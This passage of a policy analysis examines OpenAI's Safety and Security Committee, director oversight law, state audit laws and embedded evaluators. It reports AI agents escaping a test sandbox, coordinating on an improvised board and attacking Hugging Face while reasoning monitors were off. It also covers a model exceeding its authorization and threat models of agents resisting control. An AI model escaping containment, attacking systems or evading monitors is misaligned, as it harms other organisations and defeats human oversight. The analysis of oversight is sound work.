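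Experts disagreed about how much the arrangement would accomplish. Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, told KPBS (2025) that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that nonprofit control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was satisfied that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

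### How a release reaches the committee

OpenAI's staff test a new model, the Safety Advisory Group advises, and executives decide whether to launch. Company leaders brief the Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations for each major release. The committee can ask for more data, require further safeguards or stop the launch. After a launch, it receives reports on how the model behaves in public use. OpenAI also gave it the job of approving the company's safety framework.

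Kolter interprets this job broadly. He told the Associated Press that the committee was "not just talking about existential concerns" (Fortune, 2025). It might look at a system that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, or a chatbot that harms people's mental health.

The committee depends heavily on OpenAI Group for information, though not only on its executives, because members also have regular contact with the safety and security teams. The members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation works full-time on overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and those it announced were mainly for grantmaking and general operations.

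The Foundation could probably get more help if its directors wanted it. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research access and other resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation's directors therefore bear some of the responsibility if the committee is short of staff.

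Taylor, who chairs both boards, does not seem to see the Foundation mainly as an overseer. In court in May 2026, he described OpenAI Group as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may not have been describing the committee's role. Still, that division of work was odd given what OpenAI had promised the attorneys general seven months earlier.

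The committee gets its authority from the Foundation's board, which overlaps almost completely with the board of the company the committee oversees. In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One was D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a major OpenAI customer. A customer may benefit from getting a better model sooner, though a tie like this doesn't prove that a director will favour a launch.

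### Reviews and delays

OpenAI has identified few of the committee's reviews and has described only one in any detail, that of its o1 model. It said in September 2024 that the committee had examined the results of o1's safety tests and the criteria for judging whether the model was fit for launch. The committee has presumably reviewed most major models since then.

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders. Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for information or data had delayed launches many other times. He added that the company had not pushed back. Musk had accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning the organisation towards profit behind his back. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and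 dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

Kolter's testimony matters because he gave it in court and because it partly answers Weissman's complaint that the nonprofit never restrained the business. But he did not say publicly which models were delayed, what the problems were or how long the delays lasted. A two-day wait for a missing test result would be much weaker evidence of independence than a month's delay to a flagship product. He also spoke of *requesting* delays, whereas the memorandum gives the committee authority to *require* them. The company agreed each time, so nobody knows what would happen if it refused.

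Some of OpenAI's known delays have had other explanations. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported that Altman postponed a model that outsiders could download in July 2025, saying the team needed more time for safety tests. This delay could have been one of Kolter's two cases, but nothing public connects it to the committee. Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026) reported that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns. The government wanted to approve access customer by customer.

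### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI partly noticed the problem that led to the attack on Hugging Face two months before it happened in July 2026. In May, models in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment meant to contain them. Staff saw agents on separate tasks exchanging messages on an improvised board but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking skills and advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. The agents then escaped again and spent a weekend attacking Hugging Face, where they ran code on the company's servers, stole credentials and copied private code. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible about a week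 after the attack. Its automated monitors, which read the agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, had not been running on these tests.

The committee's mandate includes model development as well as release, so it covered these events. It is less clear what the committee could have ordered. The strongest measure named in the memorandum is halting a release, and OpenAI was not about to release the agents it was testing. The committee could argue that suspending a test is within its authority because it is a milder measure. The unpublished contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group might settle whether it is.

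Timing would also have been a problem, because staff had to judge within days whether a strange message board or a crashed server was serious. Part-time directors could have intervened only if someone had told them promptly, and it is not publicly known whether anyone did. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack.

Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions. The attack is weak evidence for this charge because it shows that OpenAI contained its models badly, not that any director put shareholders' money first. The rule also applies to directors, but employees seem to have made the important decisions in June and July. A better criticism is that rules for directors offer little protection when serious safety decisions never reach the board.

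### The pauses and the two Astra models

OpenAI described its August pauses in training and testing as its own decisions. The committee may have pressed for the pauses, only been told about them, or asked for longer ones before OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

The committee may be partly responsible for OpenAI still working out its safeguards for a Critical model that month. OpenAI's framework calls for a review at least once a year, but by early September the company had not updated it since April 2025, before the restructuring. The framework did not mention that the committee could stop a release. The committee approves the framework, so it could have insisted on a new version before Astra made one urgent. It may have tried, but no updated framework appeared in time.

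If the approval right works as the memorandum describes, the committee could have stopped the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It is unclear what evidence its members saw, whether they attached conditions or whether they all agreed.

Later that month OpenAI decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*).

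The committee's power to look beyond the framework's risk thresholds could be useful for this kind of problem. The thresholds measure a model's capabilities, so a disobedient model might stay below all of them and still be unsafe. But executives could have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra without the committee's help, especially so soon after the attack. They may also have expected the committee to object, in which case it influenced the decision without making it. The public evidence does not show which of these happened.

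### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September, six days after the Astra release began, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the committee. He is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and advises the US government on technology. Christiano also became a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Since he has no seat on that board, his appointment seems to meet the requirement for a second director who serves only the Foundation, about seven weeks before the deadline.

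In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these were subjective estimates, not the output of a model.

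Christiano gave two main reasons. First, AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI researchers. Better systems could then build still better ones, and he thought six months of this might produce more algorithmic progress than the previous nine years. Second, developers train AI agents to get as much reward as possible. An agent trained this way might learn to resist human control, gather resources and hide its actions if doing so helps it get reward. He considered the recent incidents evidence that this risk was more than theoretical.

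He said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices. He was encouraged that other committee members took these issues seriously, and he thought developers should slow down where necessary. He does not mention recusing himself from any committee decisions in his statement. It would be useful to know whether his government work requires him to, because he has technical knowledge that few directors have.

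Christiano also wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The standard is sensible, but the committee does badly on it. Outsiders learn the number of formal delays from Kolter's testimony, and very little else. Publishing the reasons for past delays, with dangerous details removed, would make the committee much easier to judge.

### California's lawsuit

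On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. His office had agreed thirteen months earlier not to object to their restructuring, relying partly on the committee's powers.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately omits or removes some safeguards while it trains and experiments with models, yet assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and that other agents gained unauthorised access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information.

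Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The complaint's figure of more than 80 losses of control is easy to misread because Bonta's press statement called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were cases OpenAI had reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

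The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its safety practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a large number of people. Bonta wants each defendant to pay $2,500 for every violation and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). For a company of OpenAI's size, that order could matter more than the penalties.

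The complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention the Safety and Security Committee, but they quote Christiano's warning about loss of control, attributing it to "current and former employees" without naming him. The state is therefore using a committee member's words against the foundation on whose board he sits. Neither claim is for breach of the 2025 memorandum. Bonta could have tried to enforce the committee's powers, but he is asking a court to impose safeguards directly. This may be the easier case to win, since he can show that an attack happened without proving what the directors knew. Whether the directors met their duty of oversight is a separate legal question.

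OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he said the company would keep working with Bonta's office. OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors on the day of the lawsuit.

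Pusateri had a point, because models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. But Not For Private Gain notes that those incidents happened because an outside contractor set up the tests incorrectly, while OpenAI's agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's own containment. OpenAI had also detected the problem early and failed to fix it properly. Other companies face the same risk, but that does not explain why OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July.

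No court has ruled on the allegations. If the case goes ahead, California could seek the committee's minutes and the reports executives sent it. These records might show when the committee's members learned that the agents had escaped.

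## What the law requires of directors and developers

California is suing OpenAI's two corporations, not their directors, over the attack on Hugging Face. Directors can be personally liable for failing to oversee a company, but a plaintiff has to show much more than poor oversight. Delaware's courts have developed the test over thirty years, in cases about medical referrals, ice cream and aircraft. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided such a claim about AI risk as of May 2026.

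### Two ways to fail

Caremark International, a health care company, paid about $250 million in the 1990s after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to send it patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. In 1996 William Allen, who headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, approved a modest settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that would bring serious lawbreaking to their attention. The legal blog post *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes his view that a claim that directors failed in this duty is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

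The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), after the bank AmSouth paid $50 million because its staff had failed to report suspicious transactions. The court said directors can break the duty of oversight in two ways:

- They make no real attempt to set up a reporting system.
- They set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring "red flags", meaning clear warnings of serious trouble.

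Either way, directors are liable only if they know that they are not doing their job, which the court treated as disloyalty to the company. A Delaware company can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a compliance programme and they had received regular reports on it.

Claims under the first branch looked almost hopeless until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell made only ice cream. Three people died after listeria, a bacterium, spread through its factories, and the company recalled all its products, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) recounts. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard* (2019) lists the allegations that decided the appeal: Blue Bell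 had no board committee for food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it and no procedure for bringing safety concerns to the board, and managers had seen signs of contamination before the outbreak but never passed them on.

Blue Bell pointed out that it followed food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The court replied that this did not show any effort by the *directors* to stay informed. When a board makes no such effort on an issue "intrinsically critical" to the business, a court can infer bad faith. The court assumed that the shareholders' allegations were true and ruled only that the case could continue.

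### Boeing in 2021 and 2026

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Investigators linked both to flight software that could force the plane's nose down. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors, and in September 2021 Judge Morgan Zurn let most of the case go ahead.

Boeing's shareholders had a plausible claim under each branch of the duty. Before the first crash, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular reports on it, according to The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026). That crash was a very clear red flag. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), the directors then allegedly ignored warnings until the second crash.

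Boeing settled that November. The company received $237.5 million, created a board committee for aerospace safety and promised to keep at least three directors with relevant expertise. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed the panel's bolts for a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued again, and the new case went to the same judge.

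This time, Zurn (2026) ruled for the directors in her 13 August opinion in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. She found that the board had discussed aircraft safety at every meeting and that its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The directors knew about defective parts, inexperienced workers and missing records, but they also received regular updates on efforts to fix these problems. None of the reports put them on notice of continuing lawbreaking or of a serious enough threat to the company. She wrote that directors are not liable "merely because a general risk materialized".

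The shareholders filled 95 pages of their complaint with routine reports to the board, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026). Zurn objected that their theory could turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. Her objection was sensible, because directors would otherwise be safer asking for fewer reports. But the case also shows that the oversight duty guarantees little, since Boeing's new committee satisfied the court even though the plane left the factory without its bolts.

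### Executives' duties

Until 2023, the leading oversight cases were about directors. That January, the Court of Chancery ruled that corporate officers also have a duty of oversight, in a case against McDonald's former head of human resources over sexual harassment at the company. An officer's duty normally covers only that person's area of responsibility and includes reporting red flags to superiors or the board. Lawyers still debate the extension of this duty to officers (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026).

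A later case involving the drug company Teligent illustrates this limit. The court dismissed oversight claims against the chief financial officer because compliance with drug regulations was not a core part of that job, but it let other oversight claims proceed, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*.

This duty could matter a great deal at an AI company because staff usually see a dangerous test result long before directors do. If a head of safety knowingly buried such a result, shareholders could sue that officer even if the board had heard nothing. But most of the engineers and researchers who run the tests are not corporate officers, so they do not owe this duty.

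### Why most claims fail

Shareholders who bring these claims sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. They must normally first ask the board to bring the case. They can skip this step if they show that at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially, for instance because those directors face a substantial likelihood of personal liability. Many cases end at this stage, before anyone has to testify.

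Bad faith is also hard to prove. A board can hold poor meetings, misunderstand a report or choose a weak remedy without acting in bad faith. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that, under the second branch, shareholders need to show that directors consciously ignored a clear sign of illegality or impending damage to the company, and that the sign closely relates to the harm that followed.

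Courts also let directors decide how much business risk a company takes, but not whether it breaks the law. The SolarWinds case of 2022 shows how much this distinction can protect them. Hackers had hidden malicious code in a software update that up to 18,000 customers downloaded. Shareholders argued that security was critical to a software company and that the full board had gone about two years without discussing it. The judge, Sam Glasscock, thought the board's oversight was poor but dismissed the case because the directors had given committees responsibility for security, had not knowingly let the company break the law, and had not ignored a warning so clear that ignoring it would imply bad faith. He left open whether directors could ever be liable for neglecting a pure business risk.

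Directors can have a good defence even when regulators say the law forbids their plan. The biotechnology company Illumina completed a merger despite a European order to wait, and the European Commission fined it about €432 million. Europe's top court later decided that the Commission had no jurisdiction. Shareholders sued Illumina's directors, claiming that they had *knowingly* broken the law. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026) reports that the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit on 30 October 2026. The directors had taken extensive legal advice, and the court saw their decision as a business judgement about an uncertain legal risk. The shareholders' theory differs from a claim of failed oversight, but AI developers' directors could use a similar defence while the meaning of new AI laws is unsettled.

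### Applying the test to an AI developer

Model safety is very likely central to the business of OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell little except access to their models, much as Blue Bell sold only ice cream. Google could argue that most of its income comes from advertising, but Boeing had other businesses too, and a court still let a shareholder claim against its directors proceed in 2021. *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* says that a board needs its own structure for monitoring any risk critical to the company. The post is about businesses that adopt AI, and the argument is stronger for those that build it.

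It used to be hard to say which law an unsafe model would break. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* contrasts AI with company accounts, where rules on audit committees give directors a baseline to meet. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, has narrowed that gap by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that ignores its own framework may therefore be breaking state law. This weakens the SolarWinds defence, since directors can no longer treat every safety shortcut as a business risk.

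Suppose a board reads that a new model is unusually good at hacking. This is probably the kind of general risk Zurn described in the second Boeing case, and directors can reasonably ask what safeguards are in place and do nothing more. But suppose they read that agents have escaped from a test environment twice, that the monitoring required by the company's published framework was switched off, and that staff will restart the test on Monday. If the directors knowingly do nothing and the agents attack another company that week, shareholders have a much better case.

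Some of OpenAI's staff had information similar to that in the second report before the attack on Hugging Face. But a red flag counts against directors only if they knew about it, and nobody has shown publicly that they did. Shareholders could instead argue under the first branch that the board had no working system for hearing about escapes. They would then have to explain why the Safety and Security Committee and its briefings did not count, which is much harder than challenging a board that had no committee.

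OpenAI's directors would be in a weaker position after a second, similar attack, because they could no longer claim that such an attack was unforeseeable. It would count in their favour that OpenAI's pauses and investigation look more like a response than Boeing's alleged inaction between its two crashes. A court would not ask whether the pauses were long enough to satisfy a safety researcher.

### Research and lawsuits so far

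Recent scholarship has concentrated instead on directors' reliance on AI for oversight. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Pierluigi Matera points out that companies increasingly use AI to check compliance, spot anomalies and watch for cyberattacks. The directors' information then depends on systems they may not understand. AI developers have this problem too. Having an advanced monitoring tool would not excuse directors who knew it was turned off.

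In October 2026, in research on what bad faith means, Robert Rhee distinguished the duty of oversight from intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law and corporate waste, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page. A board that chose to release a model knowing that this violated a statute would face a claim for knowingly violating the law, whether or not it had a good reporting system.

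Shareholders have begun to sue over AI, though not mainly over dangerous models. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a suit in a California federal court alleging that the board of Google's parent ignored signs that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training models on creative works, images and voiceprints. These claims fit the existing cases fairly well because they concern alleged lawbreaking and a wave of expensive litigation. It would be much harder for shareholders to sue over even a very dangerous near miss if it cost the company nothing.

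Even strong claims rarely go to trial. Yehonatan Shiman wrote on the same blog that the July 2025 trial of an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers over users' privacy was perhaps the first Delaware oversight trial involving a public company's director. The parties settled on the second day.

### Who can sue

The kind of corporation affects both what directors must pursue and who can take them to court.

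| Kind of corporation | What directors must pursue | Who can sue them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business corporation, such as Alphabet | The interests of the company and its shareholders | Shareholders, on the company's behalf |
| Public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI Group | A balance between shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public benefit | Shareholders; but a suit over the balance needs holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million worth if the company is listed and that is less |
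| Charitable nonprofit, such as the OpenAI Foundation | The charitable mission | Mainly a state attorney general; sometimes a director or member |

The directors of a public benefit corporation have the same basic duty of oversight as other directors, but they can more easily justify giving up profit for safety. Under the Delaware Code, they owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people have an interest in the company's stated benefit. Someone harmed by a model might sue the company for the injury, but could not sue the directors for neglecting the company's public purpose.

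The 2% rule leaves enforcement to large investors. In a private company worth $500 billion, a group of shareholders would need $10 billion of shares to sue the directors for striking the wrong balance. These investors may care about safety, but they also have the most to gain from a successful launch. If they sued, a court would generally defer to any informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it.

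On safety and security, OpenAI's agreement with California replaces the usual balance with a mission-only rule. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, which has no shareholders. If the committee ignored a red flag, OpenAI Group's investors could not sue its members for failing in that role, although some members might also be liable as directors of the company. The Foundation, as a large shareholder, could sue OpenAI Group's directors, but most of the Foundation's own directors also sit on that board and would be suing themselves. The attorneys general are therefore the most realistic enforcers, but they have many other charities to supervise.

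### Illinois's compulsory audits

Some states have started to require or encourage outside checks before harm occurs, whereas oversight suits come after it. Illinois has gone furthest. Its governor signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the requirement applies.

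Each developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks. Wilson Sonsini explains that the auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can impose security and confidentiality measures. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied and, according to DLA Piper (2026), make recommendations. Before the governor signed the bill, McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reported that it set criteria for the auditor's independence, including a restriction on financial ties.

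The law gives auditors a stronger claim to information than any of the company panels had, because the state can enforce it. But the audit mainly tests whether a developer follows a framework it wrote itself, so an auditor could find perfect compliance with a weak one. The developer must publish any material change to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), so outsiders could at least see if the framework was weakened. An annual audit would also take place months away from most launches.

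The penalties are small for companies of this size. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general, not private citizens, can sue to enforce the law. The audits may have more effect through the duty of oversight. An auditor's finding that a company is breaking the law is the kind of red flag that was missing from the second Boeing case, and a director who has read it cannot easily claim not to have known.

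### California's voluntary system

California has taken a more permissive route with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on the same day in 2026. One of them, Senate Bill 813, creates a system of "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models. The state's Government Operations Agency will run the system. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the system as voluntary and says the law takes effect on 1 January. An earlier version of the bill would have set up a new state commission to write the standards and decide when to suspend auditors, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

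CIO Dive reported that Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither law appears to make frontier developers hire an auditor. The laws could still help, because a developer that wants a credible review will have recognised organisations to choose from, and Illinois will need competent auditors by 2028. But a developer could choose the most lenient organisation, so the system depends on how strictly California enforces its standards.

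### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes from the text:

1. Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to stop them hacking other systems.
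2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same controls.
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" to receive reports from all these teams and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

On paper, this goes further than the Illinois audit in one respect, because the outside evaluator would examine whether safeguards work and not just whether the company follows its framework. The fourth layer would also give every signatory the kind of committee that Blue Bell and Boeing lacked. The second Boeing case suggests that such a committee would protect directors from shareholder lawsuits.

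But the accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that it created no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Each company can therefore pick its own evaluator and negotiate what that evaluator sees.

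The promises could still have some legal effect. If a company falsely told customers or investors that it had an independent auditor, they or a regulator might sue it for misleading them. A company that simply withdrew from the accord would be harder to challenge.

The accord's signatories agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, but the administration seemed in no hurry to do so. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with Trump's June order, which set up a voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models before release. On 4 October, Trump announced a federal task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

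In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan (2026) had already proposed the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, whose first title covers governing frontier AI. Their 2 June text was a discussion draft, so it imposed no duties. A federal law on frontier AI could make outside audits compulsory nationwide, or it could override the Illinois requirement before the first audit takes place.

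## Expert councils and embedded assessors since 2024

The first compulsory audits in Illinois are more than a year away. Until then, OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves which outsiders advise them and which test their models. Both formed advisory councils in 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

### Three advisory councils

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, with eight specialists in subjects such as psychology, psychiatry and children's use of technology. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists the council among the advisory groups that help guide the company's work on mental health and users' well-being. OpenAI said it remained responsible for its own decisions, so the members could only advise.

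On the day OpenAI announced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would soon offer erotica to adults who had verified their age. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the council had objected to this "adult mode". OpenAI delayed the feature, and the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that the company had shelved it indefinitely. OpenAI was also dropping side projects at the time, so it is hard to know how much the council's objection influenced the decision.

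In April 2025, Anthropic formed an Economic Advisory Council of economists to advise it on AI's effects on jobs and growth and on its own research into those effects. That August it formed a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, whose members include former US senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester and former acting defence secretary Patrick Shanahan. Part of their job is to help Anthropic find government uses for its models, so a member could serve well without questioning the company's conduct.

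All three are advisory boards, and their members depend heavily on what the company tells them. Embedded assessors are supposed to look for themselves.

### The limits of testing a finished model

Outside groups have tested early versions of OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4 in 2023. Some GPT-5 assessors could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This reasoning can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming or scheming. The assessors signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. Its standard contract also made the terms of the agreement confidential. OpenAI offered to pay every assessor but never made payment depend on the results.

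This kind of review changed OpenAI's methods at least once. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Outside reviewers recommended changes to the procedure. OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

A test shortly before release comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. It adds that the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and that a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would elsewhere. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, was preparing to become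 an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Still, the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during development, is a good example of a risk that a test shortly before release would come too late to catch.

METR had already designed a risk assessment to be repeated periodically, regardless of product launches. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer shared its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information, including how it used and monitored AI internally. METR sent each developer a private report, then published its own assessment after the developers approved what it could disclose.

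From 21 July to 11 August that year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but worked under escort and on devices that never left the premises. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public. OpenAI could redact sensitive details from the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to reveal the redacted details on their own.

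The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was more rushed. Three researchers initially got two days on site, and two further invitations brought the total to six. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", Mother Jones reported. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' summaries often missed key details or were wrong.

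### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to control the pace of AI progress, starting with embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to that first step. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Altman made a matching pledge the same day. Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

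The phrase sets a high standard, because an employee who studies model safety can normally look through code, read colleagues' messages to one another and ask questions without an appointment. Such an employee can find problems that nobody thought to put on an agenda.

*Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published by Apollo Research at the end of September 2026, warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators had too few resources or if their findings carried little weight in decisions. Influence on decisions is harder to write into a contract than access or resources.

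That same week OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak says he had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that nobody outside knows exactly what the researchers shared or with whom, so it is too early to say who is right.

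Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI wrote on X that California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not those who go to private third parties. Embedded assessors are private third parties, even though they work inside the company. If Bullock is right, an employee who tells an assessor something outside the agreed channels may have no more protection than one who tells a journalist.

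### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

| Assessor | Task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Find out whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
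| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is agreed only provisionally |
| Transluce | Review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

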